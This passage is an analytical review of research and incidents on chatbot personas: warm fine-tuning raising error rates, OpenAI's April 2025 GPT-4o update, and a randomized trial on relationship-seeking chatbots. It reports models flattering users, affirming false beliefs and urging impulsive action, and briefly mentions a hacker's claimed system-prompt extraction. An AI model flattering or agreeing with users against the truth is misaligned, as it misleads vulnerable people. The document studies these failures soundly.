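Across all four question sets, the original Qwen got 17% of plain questions wrong and the warm Qwen got 27% wrong. When the user was sad, the error rates were 18% for the original and 39% for the warm model; when the user held a false belief, they were 21% and 34%; and when the user was both sad and mistaken, they were 23% and 51%.

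### Results by condition

Qwen was the most extreme of the five models. On average across all five, warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and by 11.9 points when the user was sad. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the false belief came with any of the three emotions tested (sadness, anger or happiness). It fell to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, and high or low stakes made almost no difference.

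The appendix of the earlier version gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points warm training added to the error rate, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
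| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The averages in the last row differ a little from the published ones, which mostly come from regressions. The published figure of 11 points for questions with a false belief also includes questions that add personal remarks, while the table's 8.6 covers only questions with the false belief alone.

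The effect of sadness was less consistent than the average suggests. It widened the gap considerably in both Llama models and Qwen, but narrowed it in Mistral and GPT-4o. The warm Mistral answered more accurately when the user was sad (73% correct) than when the question was asked on its own (68%).

The paper reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, but much of this increase comes from errors they also made when the user stated no belief. In the earlier version's regression, warm training raised the error rate by 7.6 points without a false belief and by 11.0 points with one. The false belief therefore accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11 points, which suggests that warm training made the models more sycophantic but increased their general errors more.

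### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

According to the paper's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher. That range describes the worse cases, since only two of the averages above, those for sadness and false beliefs, reach 10 points. In the earlier version's results for each model and condition, the gaps range from 0.3 to 27.5 points. Only about a third are 10 points or more, and nearly all of those are for Mistral and Qwen. Each gap is an average over four question sets, so the gap on a single set may be larger.

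Some accounts also confuse percentage points with percent. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". When the user was both sad and mistaken, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%. That is a fall of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms, and the number of errors more than doubled.

Small differences in points can also be large in relative terms. GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose from 8.2% to 12.2%, an increase of 4 points but nearly 50% more errors. The average relative increase in the paper was 60%, with the largest increases on tasks where the original models rarely went wrong, such as the disinformation questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary for general readers quotes a warm model's reply to one of these questions, about whether coughing helps during a heart attack.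 The model said it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

### What the controls rule out

To check whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues first tested their general ability on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the extra errors. Llama 8B also had the smallest increase in errors on plain questions, so a lower MMLU score doesn't seem to go with a larger increase in errors.

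The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards. Refusals could still affect the main results, because the researchers excluded them from the error rates on every set except disinformation. Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts before training and only 50 afterwards, so GPT-4o graded nearly 600 more answers from the warm version than from the original. Even if all of these were wrong, they would add only about 4 percentage points to that model's medical errors. Mistral and Qwen, by contrast, refused slightly more medical questions after training.

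Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors. Warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The 143-character difference would therefore account for about 0.5 points. With length included in the regression, warm training still raised the error rate by 7.0 points.

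The most informative control used versions of Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o trained on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After this training, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. So neither fine-tuning in general nor this set of conversations can explain the loss of accuracy in the warm versions of these three models.

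The cold models also help answer the objection that GPT-4o changed the content of the replies as well as their tone. The researchers checked only 50 of the 3,667 warm replies against the originals, so even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set, or roughly 200 replies, could have been altered. But according to the earlier version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact lost in the warm rewriting would therefore be missing from the cold data too, and the cold models still did well.

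This doesn't rule out softening. If the warm rewriting added hedges to a correction or assurances that the user's mistake was understandable, the cold rewriting would probably have removed them. They are arguably content rather than tone, because they change what the user learns about being wrong. The rewriting prompt included validation as part of warmth, so the experiment can't show what warmth without validation would do.

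The cold training is also an imperfect baseline. It improved Llama 70B by 7 points on plain questions, which accounts for some of the gap between the warm and cold versions. GPT-4o's cold version was trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version. The team made no cold version of Mistral, whose warm version lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask the three original models to be warm, without training them. Accuracy fell in some conditions, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief, but the losses were smaller and less consistent than after training. On plain questions, the prompt made Llama 70B 4 points more accurate on average, so sounding warm apparently doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

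### The reply from Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues argue that the control should have been a model trained on the original ShareGPT replies with no change of tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models with about 8 billion weights each: Llama 3.1 8B and two newer models, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen3 trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three question sets that both teams used in a similar form.

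| Model | Training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Original | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, not warmth, is the root cause. They argue that the long, casual conversations in ShareGPT differ too much from the single questions in the tests. This fits the neutral controls described earlier, which also changed models more than their designers expected.

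The result is a good warning about small models, but it doesn't overturn the original experiment. The studies share only one model, Llama 8B, for which Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no effect on plain questions. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, so fine-tuning itself could have done more damage. An older ChatGPT wrote the original replies, and GPT-4o rewrote them to be warmer. If the rewriting also improved the replies, it could have hidden some of the accuracy lost by training for warmth.

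Their sycophancy test had little room to show an increase. The models gave opinions on politics, philosophy and research after the user had stated a view, and all three agreed with the user more than 90% of the time before any further training.

Some of the paper's other results support the claim that warmth reduces accuracy. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama 8B the warm system prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain these drops. The comparison slightly exaggerates the loss, because the baseline prompt told the model to focus on accuracy. However, the warm prompt raised the model's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the model organise its answers.

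Both teams may be right about the models they tested. Heavy fine-tuning on old conversations seems to harm small models whatever the tone, while tone made a clear difference in larger models with lighter training. Confirming this would require training the same large model separately on original, neutrally reworded, cold and warm replies.

### Other training methods and newer models

Commercial developers don't usually train a character by supervised fine-tuning alone, and a more careful process might balance warmth with accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this, but expect many makers of companion apps to use simple methods like theirs. They also say these apps may train on more intimate conversations than those in ShareGPT, which could make the loss of accuracy worse.

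Studies of other methods provide a little evidence. With Maiya and colleagues' loving persona, Qwen scored lower on TruthfulQA than it did without the persona, but Gemma did not. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in Qwen 2.5 7B. Its score for empathetic counselling rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%. Its TruthfulQA score didn't change, and its MedQA score rose by 2 points. This was one run on one model, and the reward didn't involve comparing answers with correct ones.

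The age of the models is a harder problem. All five in the original experiment date from 2024, and the two newer ones in the reply are far smaller than a current commercial assistant, so both studies provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the original five and lost relatively little accuracy. This might mean that stronger models are less affected, but GPT-4o was also fine-tuned differently from the other four.

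### Keeping the warmth without the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists. They tested neither idea. Both follow from their explanation that people often soften the truth to stay on good terms, and that models learn this habit from human writing.

Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. They collected 4,803 examples and had GPT-4o write direct answers for mathematics, logic and law, firm ones for mistaken users, professional ones for medicine and safety, and warm ones for emotional support. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a warm answer to every prompt. Models trained on either set of answers largely avoided the earlier losses. Across the same three models and question sets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points with uniform warmth and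 1.9 points with matched tone.

The uniformly warm models did slightly better than those that matched the tone, which counts against the idea that matching the tone protects accuracy. The improvement over ShareGPT seems to come from the choice of examples, some of which were practice questions from the same sources as the tests, including MedQA.

Matched tone did help models stay honest under pressure. One test prompts a model to argue for a falsehood, such as that the Moon landing was faked, and checks whether it stands by what it says is true at other times. Models with matched tone scored higher than uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons, which covered three models and both kinds of training data. With the task-matched data, Llama scored 42% with matched tone and 27% with uniform warmth. However, the uniformly warm models scored highest on empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons with the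 original models and those with matched tone.

A prompt may achieve something similar without further training. Shi and colleagues prompted Llama 8B to put accuracy first and to be warm only where appropriate. It scored 80% on TruthfulQA, compared with 58% under the fully warm prompt and 74% under the plain one. Its empathy score was 3.8, compared with 4.7 under the fully warm prompt and 3.5 under the plain one. It still sided with the user on 77% of the questions about opinions.

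In ordinary warm training data, a friendly reply usually gives users what they ask for, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and hard to please, and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. The resulting data contains many examples of an assistant that stays kind without giving way.

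Cheung and Yang tested this on four small models. The resulting models resisted harmful requests better than models with ordinary warm training, and still sounded warmer than the originals. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer but removed the gain in warmth, so both changes were necessary. Cheung and Yang had chosen disagreeable users after a trial on one of the four models with one of the same tests. They acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, so the other three models are better evidence.

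In Cheung and Yang's experiments, ordinary warm training made some models more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear change in refusals. Differences in the models or the tests may explain this. Cheung and Yang's method also lowered MMLU scores modestly in all four models. They didn't measure whether the models correct false beliefs, and a model that has learned to stay firm with hostile users might still agree with a sad user who is wrong.

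## What happened when personas were trained into products

OpenAI had accidentally released a sycophantic model before Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately made their models warmer and measured the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A year after that, OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to the training of one of ChatGPT's optional personas.

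Both cases involve far more people than any laboratory study, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. But OpenAI's own reports are the main source for both. The company chose which figures to publish and did not include a comparison with a version of the model trained without the suspect reward.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the GPT‑4o update as an attempt to make ChatGPT's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

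OpenAI's explanation concerns the way it combines rewards. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets scores from several sources, which reflect such things as whether the answer is correct, whether it follows the company's written rules and whether users like it. If r_k is the score from source k and w_k is its weight, the total is, in outline,

R = Σ w_k · r_k

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

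Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and users' ratings have a weight of 0.1, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.54. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.66 to 0.64.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company does not report testing the update with each change removed in turn.

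The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. He thought the differences could explain the flattery. OpenAI first responded by changing the prompt late on the Sunday after the release, which it says reduced much of the harm. That doesn't show that the prompt caused the flattery, because a prompt can also suppress behavior that came from training.

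Several checks could have stopped the release. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it ran before release was designed to track sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but here the users themselves were at risk. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model and comparing their reactions with other users'. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

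The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattering replies, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same preference then makes the new model look better in the test.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in the future. Neither account gives a measure of how sycophantic the model was before or after the update, so outsiders can't use the accounts to check whether these changes worked.

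Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted it to have. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy, but a written description of a persona can have little effect if training rewards a different one.

### The Nerdy persona and the goblins

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let users choose from several default personalities. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists four early ones, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. The system prompt for Nerd, which OpenAI calls Nerdy, described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this personality.

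*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not consider this especially alarming.

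GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time the company looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy persona accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. All other replies made up 97.5% of the total and had 33.3% of the mentions. The ratio between the two rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so a Nerdy reply was about 78 times as rich in goblins as any other.

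A playful prompt alone could have caused that difference. To look for an effect of training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies the model wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The Nerdy reward tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If these words had no effect on the reward, one would expect about half. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were.

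The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. If goblins began at 1 mention per 100,000 ordinary replies and 78 per 100,000 Nerdy replies, and training tripled both rates, they would end at 3 and 234. Nerdy would still account for two-thirds of all mentions, but people who had never chosen it would see three times as many goblins as before.

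Training on the model's own text can spread such a habit further. OpenAI reuses some replies from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made a phrase more common, more of these examples contain it, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to use it in the next batch. If each round raised the rate by 40%, five rounds would raise it more than fivefold. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

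OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy persona in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. Withdrawing the persona would by itself have cut mentions by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users received ordinary replies instead.

However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI withdrew that option. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the prompt twice told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

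GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that training had spread the habit, because there was no Nerdy prompt to produce it. It is weaker evidence of how the habit spread. The goblins could have come from the fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning or both, and OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model that left out either one.

Betley argues that reinforcement learning gives a model different personas in different settings. In this case, a reward applied in only one setting also changed the model's replies in others. This is consistent with Betley's account, which predicts that a general tendency will remain unless other training cancels it, and apparently no other reward penalised mentions of goblins. OpenAI counted words and doesn't report whether the models also became more playful or less respectful of pretension. Its figures therefore show that a verbal habit spread from the persona to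 ordinary replies, but not that the persona itself spread.

The remedy, a filter for creature words, is similarly limited because it removes only a habit that someone has noticed. The same reward may also have favoured phrases that are harder to search for.

OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story, and outsiders could see part of it in ChatGPT's replies and in the published Codex instructions. But OpenAI's figures are all shares or relative increases, so outsiders can't tell from them whether a typical user saw a goblin mentioned once a week or once a year.

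### The personas on offer in late 2026

ChatGPT still lets users choose a persona. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) lists a default style and six alternatives as of October: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also turn warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists up or down.

OpenAI illustrates the personas on a help page with sample replies to someone worried because a friend read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered. The Efficient reply includes "You are assuming intent from silence," and the Cynical one includes "people ghost their own laundry longer than that."

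OpenAI also states on the help page that a persona does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. This describes OpenAI's intent, and the page cites no supporting measurements. Ibrahim and colleagues found that even a prompt asking for warmth made some models less accurate in some conditions, so tone may be less separate from accuracy than the menu implies.

OpenAI also limits where a persona applies. If a user who has chosen the Friendly persona asks for an email or some code, ChatGPT is meant to follow the request and the context instead of the persona. Saved memories and instructions during a conversation can override the persona too, so users are supposed to be able to switch it off by asking. Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, counted it as a success when their personas persisted.

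OpenAI has not disclosed how far it trains the six current personas. Nerdy had its own prompt and its own reward. The goblin report also mentions "personality instruction-following training", which suggests that OpenAI trains its models to follow persona prompts in general. Customers who build products with OpenAI's models can use a simpler method, and OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* shows them how to set a persona with prompt text alone.

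Rival companies rely on written instructions where the method is known. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announced that Claude would lose its Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. Users can describe the tone they want in their own instructions, or save it as a "skill" they switch on with a command. Both are added to the default character that Anthropic trains into Claude. Anthropic says that output styles in Claude Code, its coding tool, directly modify the system prompt.

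Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which users write their style and tone preferences once and Gemini applies them across several office programs.

The chatbot Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has had more extreme personas. 404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts behind them, including those for a "crazy conspiracist", a doctor, a therapist and a romantic anime character. xAI therefore set these personas at least partly by instruction, though it may also have trained the model to adopt them.

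Amazon offers four styles for its Alexa+ assistant: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Amazon says the styles change Alexa's tone but not its capabilities. It is not known whether Amazon trains the styles into the model or sets them through prompts.

The goblin case shows a practical advantage of using prompts to create persona options. A company can delete a prompt and be fairly sure that its effect is gone, while a reward used in training may leave habits in later models even after the company removes it.

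### When GPT-4o was taken away

The strongest reactions to a change of persona came when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether. Wu (2026) gives the timeline in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI also removed the old model that day, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In September, an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

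Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others had lost a creative partner or a way of working they had spent substantial time building.

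Some users had named their companions, and one wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Users can move instructions and saved memories to a new model, but not the manner the old model learned in training. This may be why they described losing an individual even though ChatGPT was still available. Lai contrasts them with users of the defunct companion app Soulmate, some of whom tried to recreate their companions on other services.

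Wu's much larger collection has 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A smaller model related to GPT-4o sorted them into categories. About 40% of the posts with enough content to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. Trust and emotional continuity appeared in 37% of those posts, the model's style and the quality of its replies in 31%, and users' rights in 29%. Each post could count towards two categories.

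The protest was also about the way OpenAI had made the change. Lai found rights-based language in 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that used the strongest words for coercion, such as "forced", compared with about 15% of the others. Lai treats this as suggestive because there were so few posts. Some complaints were about performance rather than persona. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes English and Japanese users who missed the old model's warmth, but also one who said its replacement struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

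This evidence does not establish how common such feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of about ten posts per account. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If the base were the 500 million weekly users of spring 2025, the figure would be 500,000. The percentage understates the preference among people who had the choice, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

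OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more controls over tone. When it changed ChatGPT's default model again in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

### What complaints reveal about harm

Many users said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The scripts covered 14 emotional conversations of ten turns each, run five times with each model, and a judge model scored all 2,100 replies. Empathy averaged 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, respectively, and differences this small could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

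This is weak evidence that the users were wrong. All three models had system prompt instructions to be warm, which could hide a difference in their default warmth. Half of each model's conversations scored 9 or more for empathy, leaving little room for one model to stand out. The messages were scripted, so no model had months of shared history with the user. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the full GPT-5 that people were complaining about.

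The same experiment found larger differences in safety. The average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for giving safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Someone who missed GPT-4o's manner could not have noticed these differences from their own conversations.

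Complaints are good evidence that a persona has changed and that some people relied on it. Users noticed the overfamiliar tone of GPT-5.1 before OpenAI began looking for its verbal tics. The persona's sudden withdrawal may well have harmed the people who posted their distress under #keep4o, but their distress doesn't show whether the persona had been good for them. People can grieve for a companion that helped them through a depression or one that kept them away from their friends, and their posts might look much the same. Telling these cases apart would take trials that give people different personas and follow them over time.

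A persona can also harm users who don't complain. In the A/B test of April 2025, people seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o, and a user has no obvious reason to press the thumbs-down button when the model praises their bad plan.

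## How a chatbot's persona affects users' trust and wellbeing

To find out whether a persona is good for people, researchers have to assign it at random and then follow its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk for four weeks with versions of one model whose behavior ranged from distant to friendship-seeking. The friendlier versions made people more attached, but by the end the groups hardly differed in mental health or loneliness. Shorter experiments on trust and decisions have had more mixed results.

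### Trust, reliance and attachment

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects them to behave well. Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, while reliance is what they do, such as accepting a chatbot's answer or acting on its advice. Someone can say they distrust chatbots and still copy the answer because checking it takes time.

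Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot, shown by missing it or feeling sad when a conversation ends. Loneliness is the feeling of having too little company or closeness, which even people with many friends can have. Wellbeing is broader and includes mood, anxiety and depression.

A rise in trust is good only if it matches the chatbot's reliability. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts 90% of them will accept about 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a friendlier manner persuades this user to accept everything, they will accept 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so a fifth of the answers they accept will still be wrong. Another user, who accepts 76 of the right answers and only 5 of the wrong ones, trusts the chatbot less often but makes far fewer mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer is called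 over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

The problem gets worse if the friendlier manner also makes the chatbot less accurate, as Ibrahim and colleagues found after warm training.

### How Kirk and colleagues set the dose

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary one trait, relationship-seeking, by degrees. A highly relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences, tells the user more about itself as the conversations go on, and signals that it cares about the relationship.

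They produced the trait in Llama 3.1 70B by activation steering. Instead of averaging activations to find the steering vector, they trained it with a variant of DPO. They collected pairs of replies written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama itself, in which one reply sought a relationship (y⁺) and the other avoided one (y⁻). For a single pair the loss is

L = −log σ( d · β · [ log( π(y⁺|h + d·v) / π(y⁺|h) ) − log( π(y⁻|h + d·v) / π(y⁻|h) ) ] )

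Here h is the activation at layer 31, v is the vector, and d is randomly set to 1 or −1. When d is 1, the loss falls if adding v makes the friendly reply more likely relative to the distant one. When d is −1, the loss falls if subtracting v has the opposite effect. The same vector can therefore make the model friendlier when added and more distant when subtracted.

In the trial, the model used h + λv, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Zero is ordinary Llama.

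Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of the steering strength, λ. They had 297 people rate conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. The ratings rose linearly with λ, and the conversations did not become measurably less coherent. On most of 12 standard benchmarks, the steered models scored within 2% to 5% of the original model.

The researchers also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner, for example to "act more like a tool". Models whose manner was set by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25, even at strengths beyond those in the trial. The researchers chose steering over prompting partly because participants could have changed their own treatment by making such requests of a prompted model, and partly because steering gave more precise control over the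 dose.

The model's sycophancy score rose steadily with the dose of friendliness, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Friendlier chatbots therefore also agreed with users more, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement.

### Four weeks of conversation

About 400 people were assigned to each version, and they talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. They paid participants £12 an hour, and 91% of those who started stayed until the end.

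The main comparison is between the two positive doses and the two negative ones. All but the last two rows of the table give differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
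| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Neither group includes ordinary Llama, so these figures compare a chatbot that is friendlier than usual with one that is colder than usual. A company that made its existing assistant somewhat friendlier would probably see smaller effects.

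People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only about 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of the change came from people tiring of these versions (0.17 points a session) and half from people warming to the distant ones (0.19 points a session). Short tests on users, like those OpenAI used to choose its flattering GPT-4o update, therefore make a friendly persona look more popular than it will be a month later.

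Liking and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and people were less keen on the friendliest version. To see where commercial models stand, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores for relationship-seeking rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, slightly closer to the peak than to ordinary Llama.

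Attachment changed differently from liking. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew in every group, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions, but participants felt less understood over time. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

They then looked for this pattern in individuals and found that 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over time but became sadder at the end of the week. They estimated that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When they compared friendly versions that discussed emotional matters with distant ones that discussed policy, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

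"Dependence" seems a strong word for this. The classification is based only on whether each person's scores went up or down, so even a slight change counts. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose a daily routine that most had enjoyed. The largest group (45%) grew both fonder of the chatbot and sadder to stop.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior by letting participants choose, at the end, between leaving at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye. They had reported much more sadness than those who left, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions as a group than to the distant ones (p = 0.39), partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

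### Wellbeing after a month

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into the two health scores in the table, and the chatbot's friendliness made no clear difference to either.

The paper describes this as "no discernible benefit", but it also found no discernible harm. The intervals are narrow enough that a difference in emotional health of more than a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction is unlikely. People felt a little better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version than to a distant one (by 2.5 points), but this effect shrank over the month. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations had no effect on health.

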